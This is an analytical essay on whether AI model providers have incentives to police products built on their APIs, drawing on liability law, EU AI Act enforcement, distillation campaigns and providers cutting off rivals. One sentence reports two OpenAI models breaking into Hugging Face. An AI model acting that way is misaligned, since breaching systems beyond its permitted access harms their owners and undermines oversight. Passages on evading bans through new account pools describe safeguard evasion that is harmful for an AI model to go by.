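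That case concerned OpenAI's own chatbot, while *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was closer to the situation of a company whose model is used in someone else's product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google after her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims that Google had made a component of the chatbot and had knowingly assisted Character.AI. Google had much closer ties to Character.AI than an ordinary API seller has to its customers, because Character.AI's founders had worked on similar technology at Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

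US product liability law can also discourage a provider from helping. The supplier of a component that is not itself defective may be liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a defective product. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a provider not to advise the toy maker on its bear's design, even if the advice would make the bear safer.

Claiming ignorance is not a reliable defence, though. In some areas of US law, if a company strongly suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it, courts treat the company as if it knew. A provider that has published guidance about children and chatbots for years would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a problem with a talking toy bear.

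Providers also do not always behave as the argument predicts. The US law on reporting child sexual abuse material expressly exempts them from having to search for it, so a provider that wanted to avoid knowing about it could stop scanning. OpenAI and Anthropic scan anyway. Their willingness to search may not extend to romance scams, because matching files against known images costs little and public disgust at child sexual abuse material is unusually strong.

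### What the law requires providers to know

None of the main EU and US laws on AI models requires a provider to list or test the products built on its API. Several impose weaker requirements, as the table shows.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What a model provider must do | Must it inspect integrators' products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The Commission has enforced them since 2 August | Document the model and inform integrators; for the most advanced models, also assess risks and report serious incidents | No |
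| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December | Compensate people for certain harms from a defective component | No, but ignorance is no defence |
| US child abuse reporting law | In force | Report apparent abuse material that it knows about | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | If it is a large developer, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | No |
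| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January | Nothing, unless it offers a companion chatbot itself | No |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The toy bear is an AI system, and the model behind it is a general-purpose model. Information mostly flows from the provider to the toy maker, which needs to know what the model can and can't do. The toy maker has no matching duty to describe its bear to the provider.

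Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, sets out how to comply. Its signatories agree to look for serious incidents in news stories and research, and to make it easy for integrators and users to report them. If a model is involved in someone's death, the provider has 10 days to tell the authorities.

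Those 10 days begin when the provider learns that its model was involved, so this duty also depends on what the provider knows. The promise to search for incidents partly makes up for this. The duty would apply if a child died after following a toy bear's advice, but probably not if the bear talked about sex or a dating app cheated its users.

The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026). It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and integrators whose providers have not met their obligations. A parent, for example, might complain about an integrator or its provider, though the Office handles only some kinds of violation.

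The EU has few people to enforce the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities, which will supervise many of the finished products, are also behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, 高雅 reports.

The stricter rules for high-risk systems, which might have led some integrators to ask their providers more questions, won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, but is still disappointed by the delay, which also leaves the bear subject to fewer checks.

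One new prohibition did take effect on 2 December 2026, banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The "nudify" apps that got into Apple's and Google's stores are an obvious target. The ban gives a provider a good reason to remove a customer that makes such an app, but does not require the provider to look for one.

Europe's new liability directive may matter more for the toy bear. It treats software as a product, and it counts a digital service as a component if the product needs that service to work. If a defect in the model causes a bear to injure a child, the family could claim against both the model provider and the toy maker without proving that either was careless. The provider would have a defence if the fault came from the toy maker's design. It might argue, for example, that the system prompt never mentioned children.

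The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover money sent to a romance scammer. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

US state laws leave similar gaps. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report critical incidents, but it mainly covers catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than 50 people. SB 243 covers smaller harms and lets users sue, but its duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which is usually the integrator. AB 316 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. These laws may not all last, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

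### Reputation, governments and staff

Javadi and colleagues considered reputation a key reason to monitor, since no company wants its name in the "Powered by" label of a scandalous product. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that a safety failure could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. It adds that stronger safeguards could also limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models.

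A harmful product damages a provider's reputation only when people can connect the harm to the provider. The story about Kumma embarrassed OpenAI, but the BBC's test of a plush toy hurt no provider because nobody could trace the toy to one. A company that cares only about its reputation would therefore put more effort into policing products that journalists can buy than into policing scams that victims are ashamed to mention.

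Governments can do much more damage to a provider than bad press can. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), expected more such standoffs and thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. Such pressure gives providers much more incentive to control what governments fear, such as cyberattacks, than to catch a badly tested toy.

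Some people at these companies also want to prevent harm for its own sake. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later left, called the work there sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This motive is hard to measure, but it would help explain why a provider spends money on harms that rarely make the news.

Anthropic's legal structure requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing to sell shares to the public. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a victim of a harmful integration could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness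 to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is written for investors, so this may reflect how Anthropic wants to sound to them, and it is weak evidence of how the company's investigators behave.

### When the provider's own model is at risk

If providers mainly protect themselves, they should act faster against customers who threaten their business than against those who harm the public. Model copying is the best test of this. A developer can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Distillation is a normal technique when the model's owner permits it, but providers prohibit customers from using it to build rival models.

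Anthropic says it disrupted copying campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies between February and August 2026. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges from May to July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic attributed another 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days to DeepSeek.

Anthropic built classifiers to recognise this kind of extraction. It uses account metadata to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against the whole group. It also changed Claude to summarise its internal reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training a rival, and it limits how new API customers of Fable 5.1 can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after every case in its report, but it describes nothing this extensive for the fake dating apps.

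The extra effort did not stop the copying quickly. Alibaba's operators continued for up to three months, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, they switched to another. The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic measured. Alibaba's operators got through more than 60 times as many exchanges, even though Anthropic had a strong commercial motive to stop them and tools built for the purpose. Slow action against a harmful product therefore doesn't prove that a provider is indifferent.

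Copying is also easier to recognise because it needs a huge number of exchanges, often with the same unusual instructions, and its purpose is visible in the requests. The dating apps' requests looked like those of an ordinary companion app, so an engineer who cared equally about both problems might still build the copying classifier first.

Anthropic also defends the priority on safety grounds. A copied model lacks Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic's researchers found that copying general reasoning can transfer dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges barely mention those subjects. The argument is plausible, but it also suits the company. Copying is one of seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report, and the other six mostly harm people outside the company.

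### Cutting off rivals

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing service. OpenAI said it was testing its models against Claude, which it called standard industry practice (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

Notebookcheck's *Anthropic cuts OpenAI’s Claude API access over alleged terms-of-service breach* (2025) reports that OpenAI pointed out its own API was still open to Anthropic. Anthropic promised to restore OpenAI's limited access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Earlier that summer, Anthropic had blocked the coding start-up Windsurf after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI.

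The second dispute concerned Cursor, a popular coding tool that had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said Cursor would not get the upcoming Astra model.

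OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated those terms. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* described the move as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman. Cursor had an alternative in Grok 4.5, which it had already released with SpaceX's AI business. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those a provider drops.

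| Case | Whose interests were at risk | What prompted action | How fast the provider acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2023 | OpenAI's | A news story | Same day |
| Kumma, 2025 | Children's | A consumer group's report | One day |
| AkiraBot, 2025 | Website owners' | A security company's research | Before publication, about seven months after the program started |
| OpenAI's use of Claude, 2025 | Anthropic's | OpenAI staff using Claude's coding tools | Not reported |
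| Alibaba's copying, 2026 | Anthropic's | Anthropic's own investigation | Copying lasted up to three months |
| Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI's | A change of owner | Notice in the month the sale closed, with 76 days before shutoff |

These few cases don't show that providers act faster to protect their own interests. OpenAI suspended ByteDance and FoloToy about equally quickly once each story was public. Cursor got far more notice than either company.

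These cases do suggest that providers want more proof when the concern is harm than when it is ownership. FoloToy and AkiraBot's operator lost access after somebody had shown what their products did. Windsurf lost access because of a potential buyer, and Cursor because of its new owner. An innocent explanation is that who owns a company is usually public knowledge, and OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. A supplier may also simply not want to help a rival.

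When a provider gives commercial and safety reasons together, both may be true, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI, for example, said that it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure safety at scale, and that it had a new level of accountability for how people use Astra. If providers often cite safety when they act against competitors, other companies may start to doubt such claims even when the danger is real.

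### Competition over privacy

Customers can weaken monitoring, as happened when Anthropic dropped its 30-day data retention rule in 2026. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from business customers and reports that the rule had led Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing 13 days before Anthropic relented. A bank that disliked Anthropic's rule would soon be able to use OpenAI instead. Anthropic earned much of its revenue from businesses, so it had an obvious reason to respond.

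The companies' more flattering explanation is that better engineering removed the conflict between privacy and safety. This has some support, since Anthropic's talks with more than 100 companies must have taken longer than 13 days, so it was probably working on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards before OpenAI's announcement.

But Anthropic relaxed the rule before its system was ready. It accepted weaker monitoring in the meantime, a choice that can be explained by competition but not by engineering. Still, the offer covered only selected customers' internal applications, where a harmful public product was least likely. This was more careful than simply matching a competitor.

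### Enforcement that costs money

Providers sometimes turn away good customers, which a purely cynical account of their motives also has to explain. When Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, an executive expected the ban to cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder reported that the executive also accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. The ban also covered access through cloud platforms.

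Self-interest may explain part of Anthropic's decision to impose the ban, since it gave copying as one of its reasons. The ban also fits the US government's policy towards China. However, it was certain to reduce Anthropic's revenue and gave only limited protection against copying, since the largest copying campaigns took place afterwards, through fraudulent accounts.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will pay for a policy it believes in. It is much weaker evidence about harmful integrations, because the rule concerns a customer's owners, not its products. Better evidence would be a provider cutting off a large, profitable and otherwise respectable integrator because its product was hurting people. No known case quite fits, though Microsoft came close when it disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

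### Ways to change the incentives

Lawmakers could protect providers that monitor in good faith, as the Digital Services Act does for companies that store content. But if an automated flag didn't legally count as knowledge until a person read it, providers would have a reason to keep people from reading flags. A better law would protect a provider for a short time after a serious flag, perhaps a week, and then treat the provider as knowing what a reasonable review would have found. Javadi and colleagues point out that a legal duty to monitor could also supply the public-interest exception that European privacy law requires for analysing sensitive data.

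Governments could also extend incident reporting to harmful products that fall well short of a catastrophe. A provider might have to report every integration it closed for fraud or endangering children, with the date of the first harmful request and the number of people the product reached. Regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, 高雅 reports.

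On its own, a reporting duty would penalize the providers that look hardest for harmful products, because they would have the most to report and receive the worst press coverage. A provider that found nothing would have a clean record. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping the names of individual products confidential and asking each provider how many customers it had investigated. They would also need to set the reporting threshold high enough that reports of advertising spam don't overwhelm a small office.

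Independent audits would address the problem more directly, because an auditor could plant test products or sample integrators at random to measure what a provider misses. If the auditor had a duty of confidentiality, the provider would not have to publish its customer list. The EU already requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor that depends on the provider for its next contract may be too lenient, so it would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor and bill the provider. Customers with zero data retention would still be hard to audit, except by testing their products from outside.

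Providers' incentives would change the most if they shared liability with integrators. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers with products for children, and 100 of the products are unsafe and will each cause $100,000 of harm on average. Checking all 2,000 at $2,000 each would cost $4 million and, if the checks caught 90% of the unsafe products, would prevent $9 million of harm. But a provider that pays for none of the harm would save nothing by checking, and one that pays for a quarter of it would save only $2.25 million. The checks would save the provider more than they cost only if it paid for more than about 44% of the harm.

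A provider's incentive to look for harmful products depends as much on the kind of liability it faces as on the amount. If a victim has to prove that the provider knew about the danger, looking creates a risk because it can produce that proof. Strict liability for injuries, as under Europe's new directive, removes much of the reason to look away, since the provider is liable for a defect whether or not it knew, and looking can only help it. An indemnity could restore that reason by making the toy maker cover the provider's losses, but only if the toy maker could pay.

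A serious drawback of liability is that providers can avoid it by refusing customers. Checking the toy bear costs $2,000, and the provider may earn less than that from it, so the provider might ban toys, as Google already does. Providers could instead charge toy makers for the check. A $2,000 fee spread over eight thousand bears would add 25 cents to the price of each.
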